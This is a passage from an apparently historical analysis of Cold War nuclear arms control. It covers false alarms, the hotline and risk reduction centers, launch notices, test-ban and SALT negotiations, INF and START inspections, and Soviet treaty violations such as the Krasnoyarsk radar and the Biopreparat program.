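A larger false alarm followed on 9 November. Software that simulated a Soviet attack for a computer test got into the live displays at NORAD, the American–Canadian command that watched for missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's command plane for nuclear war, without the president aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account from the memoir of Robert Gates, a later CIA director. Odom phoned Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to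 say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call President Carter when Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. NORAD's officers said they had thought almost from the beginning that the alarm was very probably false. They could never reproduce the fault exactly.

On 3 June 1980 a NORAD computer sent other command centers missile counts in which 2s had replaced some of the zeros. The counts showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, but the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert. The same fault recurred on 6 June while NORAD was running the computers to find its cause. Engineers blamed a 46-cent chip, although they couldn't get it to fail again in later tests. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a research project on Russia's arsenal, compared the declassified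 documents and found that official accounts of these alarms differ in places.

The Soviet warning system failed on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner. A satellite reported five missile launches from the United States, apparently because its sensors registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that the ground radars had detected nothing. Much of this story depends on his own recollections.

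In all these cases, people prevented a wrong decision by comparing one warning system with another. There is no sign that any agreement helped. One obstacle to using the hotline was time. If Moscow took as long as Washington to send and translate messages, a question and its answer would have taken about half an hour, roughly the flight time of an ICBM. A coded question would have saved perhaps ten minutes. A denial would also have been weak evidence, because a government that had just launched an attack would deny it too. Asking might have alarmed the other side by revealing that someone in the enemy's capital thought a war had begun.

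The agreements did not make the two governments much franker with each other. On 14 November 1979 Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the recent false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had informed the top American leaders. The Pentagon and Brzezinski shaped a reply that called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, described the proposed reply as "kindergarten stuff". Washington had to notify Moscow formally only if the incident could have led to nuclear war, and American officials were unwilling to admit that it could have.

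### Risk reduction centers and launch notices

In 1983 a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centers in Washington and Moscow that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock, discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage crises. Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as navy secretary. The agreement of September 1987 set up only an office in the State Department and another in the Soviet Defense Ministry to exchange the notices that other agreements required. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, found that the Soviet delegation had insisted on confining the centers to nuclear matters.

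Some of the centers' first work was handling notices under the launch notification agreement of May 1988. Each side had to announce every launch of an ICBM or a long-range submarine missile at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads would land. The 1971 agreement had required notice only of launches toward the other country. Reagan had proposed notice of all test launches in 1982, but the Soviet Union would not then agree to such measures outside a wider arms treaty.

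Launch notices reduce the number of real launches that a warning officer has to interpret, though they do not prevent false alarms caused by a faulty chip or a satellite error. The reduction matters because, as the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued, a false alarm like those of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test.

The notices have continued even when relations have been very bad. Alberque and colleagues report no known interruption since 1988, and say Russia notified Washington before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in 2024. They infer that the notices have continued since New START expired in February 2026, because neither side has accused the other of stopping. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect because governments keep most compliance information confidential.

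The centers exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that such counts aren't evidence of a lower risk of war, and that little public evidence shows that the centers helped prevent war. They rely instead on two later cases. In 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian Foreign Ministry that they planned to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers watching for missiles. The launch set off an alarm, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Sending the notice through the Russian center might have prevented this.

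The other case is the American alert of 11 September 2001, when the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the level it had used in October 1973. It told Russia through the centers that the alert was not directed at it. The United States could have sent a similar reassurance over the hotline in 1973 but did not, because it wanted Moscow to worry.

Two agreements of 1989 extended the same approach. The Dangerous Military Activities Agreement, signed in June, covered peacetime encounters between the two armed forces on land and in the air as well as at sea. It set out how troops or aircraft that strayed across a border should communicate with the other side, so that neither side would shoot first. It also restricted interference with military command networks and the use of lasers that could injure people. A joint commission was to meet every year. The Cold War ended soon afterward, so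 the agreement's record as a restraint between enemies is short. In September the two governments agreed to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. This requirement would not have covered Able Archer 83, which took place mostly in command posts.

### Why cheating gained little

Governments had no more to gain from breaking most of these rules than from following them. A government that tests a missile without notice, for example, avoids sending one message but risks frightening a country that can destroy it. The rules resembled the one about which side of the road to drive on, which drivers follow even if they dislike each other.

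Each side could also check, without inspectors, much of what the other did. Satellites detected missile launches, and a captain could see whether the other ship gave way. If a government had tried to disguise a first strike as an announced test, warning systems would have detected the difference within minutes, because a first strike would have required hundreds of missiles on many different paths. This protection is weaker where the notices are looser and the countries are closer together. Alberque and colleagues criticize a 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan for allowing several launches in the same announced period, because this could raise fears of a surprise attack under cover of a test.

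Cheating was more tempting at sea, where harassment could disrupt an exercise or drive away a spy ship. But each navy could retaliate in kind, and the two would meet again at the next annual review. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation under these conditions, and the meetings can help keep a misunderstanding from starting a cycle of retaliation.

Adversaries don't always share an interest in avoiding collisions. A government that deliberately creates danger to make the other side leave has little reason to want a rule that reduces that danger. Pedrozo argued against a similar agreement with China because the two countries disagreed about whether American ships could gather intelligence near the Chinese coast, and because most of the harassment came from civilian vessels that a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover.

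### Talk, threats and lies

Many critics regard such measures as little more than talk. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, denies that the planned US–China channel for AI incidents is arms control, because it restrains neither country and has no means of enforcement or verification. She still thinks such voluntary measures could reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The Cold War agreements fit Schelling and Halperin's broader definition of arms control. They were also formal commitments, though they carried no penalties.

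The criticism fits the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement much better than the naval agreement, which changed what captains did. The evidence on the hotline is harder to judge because, as Ruhl points out, most crisis messages are classified and nobody can know what would have happened without it.

Leaders also used the hotline to threaten each other. On 10 June 1967, as Israeli forces advanced in Syria, Kosygin told Johnson that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions, including military". Johnson moved the American fleet closer to Syria while his diplomats pressed Israel to accept a ceasefire, which took effect that day. A threat that arrives quickly and in plain words is at least hard to misunderstand, and Johnson could answer it before either side had sent troops. But a fast line also makes it easier to issue an ultimatum with a deadline of a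 few hours.

The hotline could also be used to lie. In December 1979 Carter used it to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, although those troops had just killed its leader. Carter had other sources of information and was not deceived, and he said publicly that Brezhnev's explanation was false. The exchange did not change Soviet policy.

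A direct line is also useless if nobody answers. Ruhl writes that China has ignored crisis lines to the United States, including during the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023. Washington and Moscow avoided that problem partly through routine. By 1977 the hotline's operators in the two capitals were working together every hour, and the risk reduction centers now test their link every two hours, whether or not their governments have messages to send.

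## Limits on weapons and how compliance was checked

Unlike a ship's maneuvers at sea, missiles in a warehouse can't be seen from outside, so agreements to limit weapons depended on what each superpower could find out about the other's forces. For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors to its military sites, so the two governments mainly limited what each could observe from outside the other's territory. They usually didn't restrict what they couldn't observe, and the arms race often shifted to those areas.

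### The test-ban talks

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. A test in the air scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, but an underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. The scientists concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Inspectors might still have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor to learn what had caused it.

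The United States at first wanted 20 such visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960 but withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Arms Control Association notes that in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept inspections after all, but only two or three. The United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten, then to seven in February 1963. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but neither government moved any further.

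The Americans based their figure of seven inspections on how much checking would deter cheating, while the Soviet government offered three but thought none were necessary, so compromise was difficult even though the numbers were close. In the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22* (1963), the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin describes the offer as a gesture of good will, meant to help Kennedy with his difficulties at home. William Foster, who led the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had told him a few days earlier that a number would be useless if other parts of the procedure could block the inspections, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16*.

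The two sides may also have misunderstood each other. Soviet negotiators insisted that the American ambassador Arthur Dean had told them in the autumn of 1962 that two to four inspections would be enough. The United States denied it, as the U.S. Department of State's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11* shows. If Khrushchev believed the Soviet account, he thought he had already met the American demand when Washington asked for seven inspections.

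He also had a military reason to keep inspectors out, an example of the transparency–security trade-off. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". An inspector on the way to an earthquake zone might see airfields, railways and missile sites, or notice how few there were.

On 15 July 1963, the first day of the final talks in Moscow, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. Harriman, the American envoy, saw no point in arguing. According to Foreign Relations of the United States, he and his British colleague said they would accept a ban on tests in the air, space and water, which needed no inspections. The negotiators finished the text in ten days. The treaty permits underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country. According to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test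 Ban Treaty (1963)*, it also forbids peaceful nuclear explosions in the three banned environments, because nobody could tell them from weapon tests without further controls.

Another obstacle to a complete ban, besides verification, was that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing. They accepted the limited treaty on conditions that included an active underground testing program and better detection equipment. According to a secret history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), the equipment did improve, and by July 1965 the agency calculated that three inspections a year would detect as much as seven would have in 1963. The Joint Chiefs replied that a few inspections would make little difference, because the tests they feared would go unnoticed and nobody would have a reason to request an inspection.

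Foster's agency suggested ways around the quota. One was to let a state demand an inspection after a suspicious event and leave the treaty if the other side refused. Another was to ban only tests that caused tremors above magnitude 4.5, since instruments could identify all but about nine such events a year. In 1974 the superpowers signed a treaty that also used a threshold, banning tests above 150 kilotons.

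### The freeze of 1964 and SALT I

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a freeze on the numbers and kinds of their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. In June, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Actions*, his officials had still not settled how to check compliance, including what controls to apply to missile launchers and whether inspectors making spot checks would also need aerial surveillance.

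The proposal called for extensive inspections, which Moscow refused. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials did not want them either. Inspectors who examined reentry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere, might have learned about American warheads and the devices that helped them get past missile defenses. The officials decided that opening American reentry vehicle factories to inspectors would harm the United States, but that they could not judge Soviet compliance without access to the Soviet factories.

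Eight years later, SALT I limited many of the same weapons without any inspectors. The freeze would have covered missiles, while SALT I covered launchers, meaning underground silos and the tubes on submarines. A silo takes many months to dig and line with concrete, and a satellite can photograph the site on every clear day, but it cannot count missiles in storage. By limiting launchers, the negotiators accepted that either side might have spare missiles, which mattered less without a silo ready to fire them.

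Coe and Vaynman treat the two negotiations as a test of their theory, since a similar deal failed when it needed inspectors and succeeded when satellites were good enough. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, although later ones were much better. An American list of options from the 1960s, published by the U.S. Department of State, already suggested that the country's own surveillance "may be satisfactory" for checking a cut in long-range forces.

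The military balance had also changed. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind, whereas by 1972 it had more ICBMs than the United States. Better satellites explain why Washington stopped insisting on inspectors, but they don't explain as well why Moscow became willing to sign.

### The terms of the 1972 agreements

The Interim Agreement stopped both countries from starting new ICBM silos and set these ceilings:

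| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

Neither country could have the maximum number of both kinds of launcher. To reach 710 submarine missiles, for example, the United States had to give up 54 old ICBMs. The U.S. Department of Defense's official history *SALT II* gives this ceiling as 744, but the agreement's protocol sets it at 710. That is the 656 submarine missiles the United States already had plus the 54 replacements.

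The Soviet ceilings were higher because the United States was ahead in warheads, accuracy and bombers, none of which the agreement limited. Many senators still disliked the unequal numbers. At the urging of Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favored a strong defense, Congress asked that any later treaty give both sides equal totals.

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two missile defense sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each site could have 100 interceptors, and the two had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that together they could not defend a whole region, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. Congress would not pay to defend Washington, and the Soviet Union was not interested in defending silos, so in 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow. The United States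 kept its site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but Congress soon closed it.

The treaty also banned defenses based at sea, in the air or in space. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, point out that it permits only the items it lists. This made compliance easier to check, because an observer who saw an unfamiliar type of missile defense did not have to work out which rule covered it.

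The limits on radars were particularly useful because a missile defense needs large radars to track incoming warheads, and these take years to build and are hard to hide. Interceptors are much smaller, so a government could stockpile them in secret. As long as neither side built the radars for a national defense, neither could achieve a breakout, which means exceeding the agreed limits before the other side can respond. Early-warning radars look much like the ones that guide interceptors, so the treaty required new ones to stand on the country's borders and face outward, where they would be less useful for defending the interior. The Soviet Union later broke this rule with a radar at Krasnoyarsk.

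### Satellites and the private commission

The 1972 agreements refer to "national technical means of verification", a deliberately vague phrase that covered radars and listening posts as well as satellites, which the agreements do not mention. The United States did not publicly admit that it had photographic spy satellites until 1978.

The texts in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library and from the Aerospace Corporation (2021) show that in both agreements each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of checking compliance and not to impede them with "deliberate concealment measures". The ban on concealment exempted existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. The promises were still a large change for Moscow, which had once denounced observation from space as espionage. They were also easy to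 enforce, since a government that interfered with the other side's satellites could expect the other side to do the same.

A photograph may show that something has changed but not why, so the ABM Treaty set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials could discuss ambiguous activities. They met privately in Geneva, and the commission could not punish either country. According to NTI, a Washington research group, the commission's tasks also included agreeing on how to dismantle old weapons.

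In 1973, American satellites photographed new Soviet silos of an unusual design. Soviet officials said the silos were for launch-control equipment, and American intelligence eventually agreed. The Soviets complained about large covers that the United States had put over some silos during construction, and the Americans made the covers smaller. According to a State Department account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, in every case the United States had raised, either the activity stopped or further information eased the concern.

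That is the American government's assessment of its own treaty, and it covers only the early years. Still, the commission let each side discover when the other had misread its actions. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, such discoveries are what allow two peaceful but suspicious states to avoid permanent conflict. The commission's privacy also helped, because officials could correct a mistake without admitting it in public.

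### Why SALT I left out MIRVs

The most damaging gap in SALT I was that it did not limit MIRVs. The usual explanation is that satellites could not count the warheads on a missile.

The United States and the Soviet Union could each have monitored a ban on MIRV tests without inspectors. Each could use radars and ships to observe a missile releasing several warheads during a flight test, and no military would rely on MIRVs it had never tested. But the United States began testing MIRVs in 1968 and the Soviet Union did not until 1973, so a test ban would have preserved the American lead.

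In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with inspections that it had every reason to expect Moscow to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that allowed tests, which would have let it catch up. The United States would have had no way to check whether Soviet factories were making MIRVs. The Nixon administration was not eager for an agreement. According to Burr, Kissinger had warned in May 1969 that a MIRV ban would leave the United States with fewer warheads to retaliate after a Soviet first strike.

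The Americans started deploying MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviets followed about five years later. Soviet missiles had more throw weight, so they could carry more and larger warheads. According to the Pentagon's history, Schlesinger, who became defense secretary in 1973, feared that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. The American lead in MIRVs did not reassure him, because the warheads on American submarines were too small and inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos. In December 1974, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs when there was still time to prevent it.

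There is disagreement about how dangerous this made the world. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs thought a successful attack on the American silos would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the Air Force considered the threat greatly exaggerated. National Security Council staff pointed out that American submarines could retaliate even if every silo were lost. But there were real military drawbacks for both sides, since each bought thousands of warheads and then worried about the other's.

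### SALT II and the coded signals

SALT II's rules let each side count the other's missiles with MIRVs without opening them. Once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if some carried only one warhead. Launchers that looked like MIRV launchers could also be counted as such. At two Soviet bases, for example, silos for missiles with and without MIRVs were hard to tell apart, and Moscow agreed to count them all as MIRV launchers. The rules therefore overstated some forces.

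The treaty set equal limits for both countries, each one included in the limit above it:

| What counted | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 at first, then 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
| MIRV launchers, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Launchers for missiles with MIRVs, on land and at sea | 1,200 |
| Launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs | 820 |

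The first ceiling was close to what the countries already had. In 1972 Kissinger's committee had considered ceilings of 2,200 (the American level), 2,500 (the Soviet level), and about 1,500, which would have required large cuts. SALT II also limited each ICBM to ten warheads and each submarine missile to 14. Each country could introduce only one new type of ICBM and make only small changes to the size and throw weight of existing types.

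Photographs could not show whether a missile's throw weight had changed, so the United States depended on intercepting telemetry, the data that a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. Analysts can use measurements such as acceleration and fuel use to work out how heavy the missile is, how much it can lift and when it releases its warheads. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt more of its telemetry. In early 1979 the United States also lost two listening posts in Iran that had monitored Soviet launches, because of the revolution there.

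As a compromise, the two governments agreed that each could encrypt its telemetry except when doing so impeded verification of the treaty. They then disagreed over which encryption impeded verification. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating the rule, and Soviet officials asked which signals the Americans needed. The administration refused to answer because a list would have revealed what US listening posts could intercept and decode. The transparency–security trade-off usually arises because the inspected country has secrets to protect, but in this case the country doing the checking had them too.

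SALT II never came into force, but it led to one lasting change when Moscow gave official numbers for its own long-range forces, which the Americans could compare with their photographs. During SALT I, the Soviet delegation had worked largely from American figures for Soviet weapons.

### Why the INF Treaty needed inspectors

Satellites were much less useful for monitoring the missiles the superpowers aimed at each other's territory and allies in and around Europe. The Soviet SS-20 traveled on a large truck, and its crew could move it at night and hide it in a forest or a garage. If satellite images showed ten launchers on Monday and ten on Thursday, analysts could not tell whether they were the same ten.

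According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile-related sites early in the INF talks. Moscow refused, as some American officials had expected. Because a Soviet refusal made Washington look better, American governments sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves.

By 1987 the Reagan administration could no longer count on the Soviet Union to refuse its demand for broad inspection rights. That April, Gorbachev offered intrusive inspections to Secretary of State Shultz, and the chief Soviet negotiator wanted inspectors to go inside missile factories, while the Americans were asking only to stand at the gates. The administration began to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn in American plants about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. Critics called the original demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal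 because in theory it would have let Soviet inspectors into a cereal factory. The CIA recommended having no inspections. The administration dropped its demand and asked for access to a limited number of listed sites.

Soviet leaders had changed their minds for different reasons. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were. The politicians overruled him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that resistance to inspections was mostly an attempt to hide failings. Khrushchev had feared much the same discovery in 1963, but Gorbachev's government no longer thought such exposure would endanger the country. Inspections even helped Gorbachev find out what his own military was doing.

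Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that the treaty became possible when both governments judged the risk to their secrets to be small. The Soviet evidence also shows that the secrets had partly belonged to the generals. The talks fit Vaynman's argument that doubt about an enemy can make a closely monitored deal worth trying, since Gorbachev's rise had left Washington less certain that Moscow would cheat.

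### Watching the gates

The treaty required each country to declare its missiles and where it kept them. In the summer of 1988, American teams checked the declarations at about 130 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams visited about 30 American ones. Inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed. Each side could also make up to 185 short-notice visits to declared sites over 13 years, with a limit of 20 a year at first and fewer later.

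By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, 654 of them SS-20s, and the United States had destroyed 846. Both governments removed and kept the nuclear warheads and guidance equipment before destroying the missiles, so inspectors never had to examine a warhead.

The plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometers east of Moscow, posed a special problem because it had assembled the SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, an ICBM that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had nearly identical first stages and left the plant in similar closed canisters. American inspectors would learn a great deal about the SS-25 if they opened every canister, but if they opened none, the Soviet Union might ship new SS-20s disguised as SS-25s.

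The solution was to inspect what left the factory. Up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and could stop and measure any departing vehicle large enough to hold an SS-20. They could look inside only eight canisters a year. For the others, the United States built an X-ray machine called CargoScan. The two missiles had second stages of different sizes, and CargoScan scanned only enough of each canister to show the difference. The Soviets watched its use closely and later alleged that its images were several centimeters larger than the agreement allowed. In early 1990 they sent some missiles out without a scan, over American protests, until the two sides agreed on how to operate the machine.

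Inspectors at missile bases used a different sensor, which counted neutrons from outside the canister. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the pattern of radiation around the two missiles differed, and inspectors could tell them apart without seeing the warheads.

Soviet inspectors had the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. They had less to find, since the plant no longer made anything resembling a banned missile, but their presence made the arrangement reciprocal. Soviet negotiators could hardly have agreed to resident inspectors only in their own country.

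American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some missiles. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated that the Soviets had hundreds more SS-20s than they declared. Two things made this risk tolerable. Under a complete ban, a single missile seen in the open would prove a violation, and crews could not openly train with hidden missiles. The Soviet Union also had thousands of warheads on ICBMs that could reach the same European targets, so a few hidden SS-20s would have gained it very little.

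### START I

Limits on intermediate-range missiles served as a trial for limits on the more important long-range ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. The Americans worried more about their secrets as the stakes rose. In February 1988 Shultz told colleagues that they would have to weigh how intrusive they wanted START's inspections to be against the effect on American security.

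The treaty of July 1991 limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. Warheads were tallied under agreed counting rules, so the real number could be much higher than 6,000. Each type of missile counted as having a set number of warheads, such as ten for the largest Soviet ICBM. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead even if it carried a dozen or more bombs. The negotiators deliberately counted bombers leniently because they take hours to reach their targets and are a poor choice for a surprise attack.

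The two governments exchanged detailed data on the numbers, locations and dimensions of their weapons and updated it every six months. They also notified each other when they moved or destroyed weapons. A false entry was risky because the other side could compare it with satellite photographs, earlier entries and inspectors' findings. START also settled the telemetry dispute by requiring each side, with few exceptions, to stop encrypting its test data and to give the other a recording after each flight.

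Inspectors could make up to ten visits a year to check that a missile had no more warheads than the rules assigned to it. They chose a missile, and the host took off the nose cone and covered the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Each side could also ask the other to open the roofs of its mobile-missile garages within 12 hours so that satellites could count the missiles.

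The ABM Treaty took up four printed pages, plus three of agreed statements, while START and its annexes ran to hundreds. START came into force only in December 1994, three years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its inspections are good evidence of what is technically possible but weaker evidence of what two hostile governments would tolerate, because Russia and the United States were then on much better terms.

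### How much checking was enough

No system could detect every violation, so each government had to decide what chance of detection was good enough. Nixon's officials asked for "adequate" verification, which in practice meant detecting any cheating that mattered militarily in time to respond. Reagan's officials said this was too lax and asked for "effective" verification. In 1988 Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, defined "effective" to mean nearly the same thing as "adequate".

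The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues in *The Politics of Verification* (1999) that such standards are political judgments. Scientists can estimate the chance of detecting a five-kiloton explosion, but they cannot say how much a missed one would matter, or how far to trust Soviet explanations of an ambiguous tremor. People who disagree about those questions will disagree about verification even if they accept the same measurements. People may also demand better verification as a convenient way to oppose a treaty.

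The American debate of 1965 supports her. McNamara thought that new seismic instruments had greatly improved detection and wanted to ask for fewer inspections. The Joint Chiefs thought that secret Soviet tests could still change the military balance. Better detection did not reassure them, partly because they valued their own tests and feared the consequences of missing a Soviet one.

The INF Treaty gives some support to Coe and Vaynman's view that strict enough inspections could satisfy the hawks. It had the strictest inspections of any superpower agreement to that point, and the Senate approved it 93 to 5. But the Joint Chiefs had said in 1965 that a few inspections would hardly help, and the Reagan administration rejected stricter inspections than those it finally accepted. In both cases, officials were also weighing how much they wanted an agreement.

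Baker found no known major failures in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START I and New START. These systems detected the few known serious violations, such as the development of a banned missile. However, there are few cases, and they do not include any violations that went undiscovered.

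## Cheating, restraint without treaties, and collapse

The Soviet Union broke at least two of the agreements it signed in 1972. One violation was a radar in Siberia, which American satellites found during its construction. The other was a biological weapons program, and Western governments learned how large it was only after a Soviet scientist defected in 1989. Soviet leaders feared nuclear war throughout these years, but that fear did not prevent either violation.

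### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983, American analysts noticed a huge new radar north of Krasnoyarsk in satellite photographs. It looked like the radars the Soviet Union had built elsewhere to warn of missile attack. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars of that kind only on a country's borders, facing outward. This one stood about 750 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across some 4,000 kilometers of Soviet territory.

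Soviet officials said the radar would track satellites, which the treaty allowed. The Americans didn't believe them, because the radar's position and angle suited missile warning much better. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later it called the radar a violation without qualification. Some American officials suspected preparations for a breakout. Moscow complained about new American radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1985 it offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work on those two, and Washington refused.

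The private commission in Geneva had cleared up several suspicions in the 1970s, but it couldn't settle this one, because there was no misunderstanding to correct. In September 1987 Gorbachev's government let three members of Congress tour the site. They found shoddy, unfinished buildings and judged that the radar was poorly suited to guiding interceptors. Gorbachev halted construction the next month. The Reagan administration said in 1988 that it could not conclude a START treaty until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. In September 1989 Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and in October he admitted to the Soviet parliament that it had broken the treaty.

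The Soviet Union seems to have chosen the illegal site to save money. Its warning network had a gap toward the North Pacific, where American missile submarines patrolled. A legal site would have been much farther away, on permafrost, and far more expensive. The Soviet Union therefore broke the treaty partly out of fear of a surprise attack, which the treaty was supposed to make less likely.

The satellites kept Moscow from gaining anything by the violation, but they didn't deter it. Whoever approved a building that size must have expected the Americans to photograph it. The radar never went into service, and for six years it gave American opponents of arms control their best example. The United States could safely argue for that long because one radar did not threaten its ability to retaliate.

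### The secret biological weapons program

Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that poorer countries might copy them. The Biological Weapons Convention of April 1972 then banned its members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

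Within about two years, the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, an organization that developed biological weapons while posing as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, defected in 1992 and said the whole program had employed about 60,000 people at its peak. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases.

The outside world had one strong hint in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory but couldn't prove it. In 1994, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues finally showed in *Science* that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

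Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British governments confronted Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites, where Soviet hosts hid or explained away much of the evidence. President Yeltsin acknowledged the biological weapons program the following year. It had continued under Gorbachev while he was opening missile plants to American inspectors.

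Coe and Vaynman's model helps explain why this treaty failed. With the starting values given earlier, a state gains 0.71 by arming in secret. If nobody can detect unfinished work, it risks losing only 0.19. The incentive to cheat is even stronger for biological weapons, because the model assumes that a rival notices successful arming at once, whereas the Soviet Union kept even finished weapons secret.

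Without inspections, the United States also could not prove it had kept its own promise. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the American renunciation was a trick. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the former American sites and found them abandoned or turned to other work.

The two violations differ in the threat involved as well as in monitoring. Soviet leaders had learned from casualty briefings to dread nuclear missiles, while an enemy's secret stock of anthrax posed no comparable threat to the country's survival. The United States complied with the convention without inspections because it didn't want the weapons, but monitoring mattered for the Soviet government, which did want them.

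### Osgood's graduated steps

Governments sometimes held back without a treaty. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood explained how two frightened enemies might begin, using a method he called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction). One side announces that it wants to reduce tension, describes a small step it will take, and invites the other side to respond in kind. It then takes the step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything. Each step should be easy for the enemy to check and should leave the first side able to retaliate.

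If the enemy reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If it takes advantage, the first side responds only enough to restore the balance and then tries again. Tit for tat stops cooperating after one refusal, but Osgood wanted governments to keep trying for a while because a suspicious enemy would probably dismiss the first step as a trick.

Kydd's work on costly signals suggests a weakness in this plan. An aggressive government can easily copy a small step, so one step proves little. A long series of steps is more convincing but also more dangerous for the side that goes first.

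The superpowers tried something like this at least four times, though not always with Osgood in mind.

| Case | What the other side could see | How easily a government could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing moratorium, 1958–61 | Explosions in the air, but not preparations for them or small underground tests | Within weeks for a government that had prepared in secret |
| Cuts in bomb material, 1964 | Published American plant closures, but little of what Soviet plants produced | Fairly easily, because both kept large stocks and working plants |
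| Observance of SALT II, 1979–86 | Silos, submarines and most bombers | Slowly, because new launchers took years to build |
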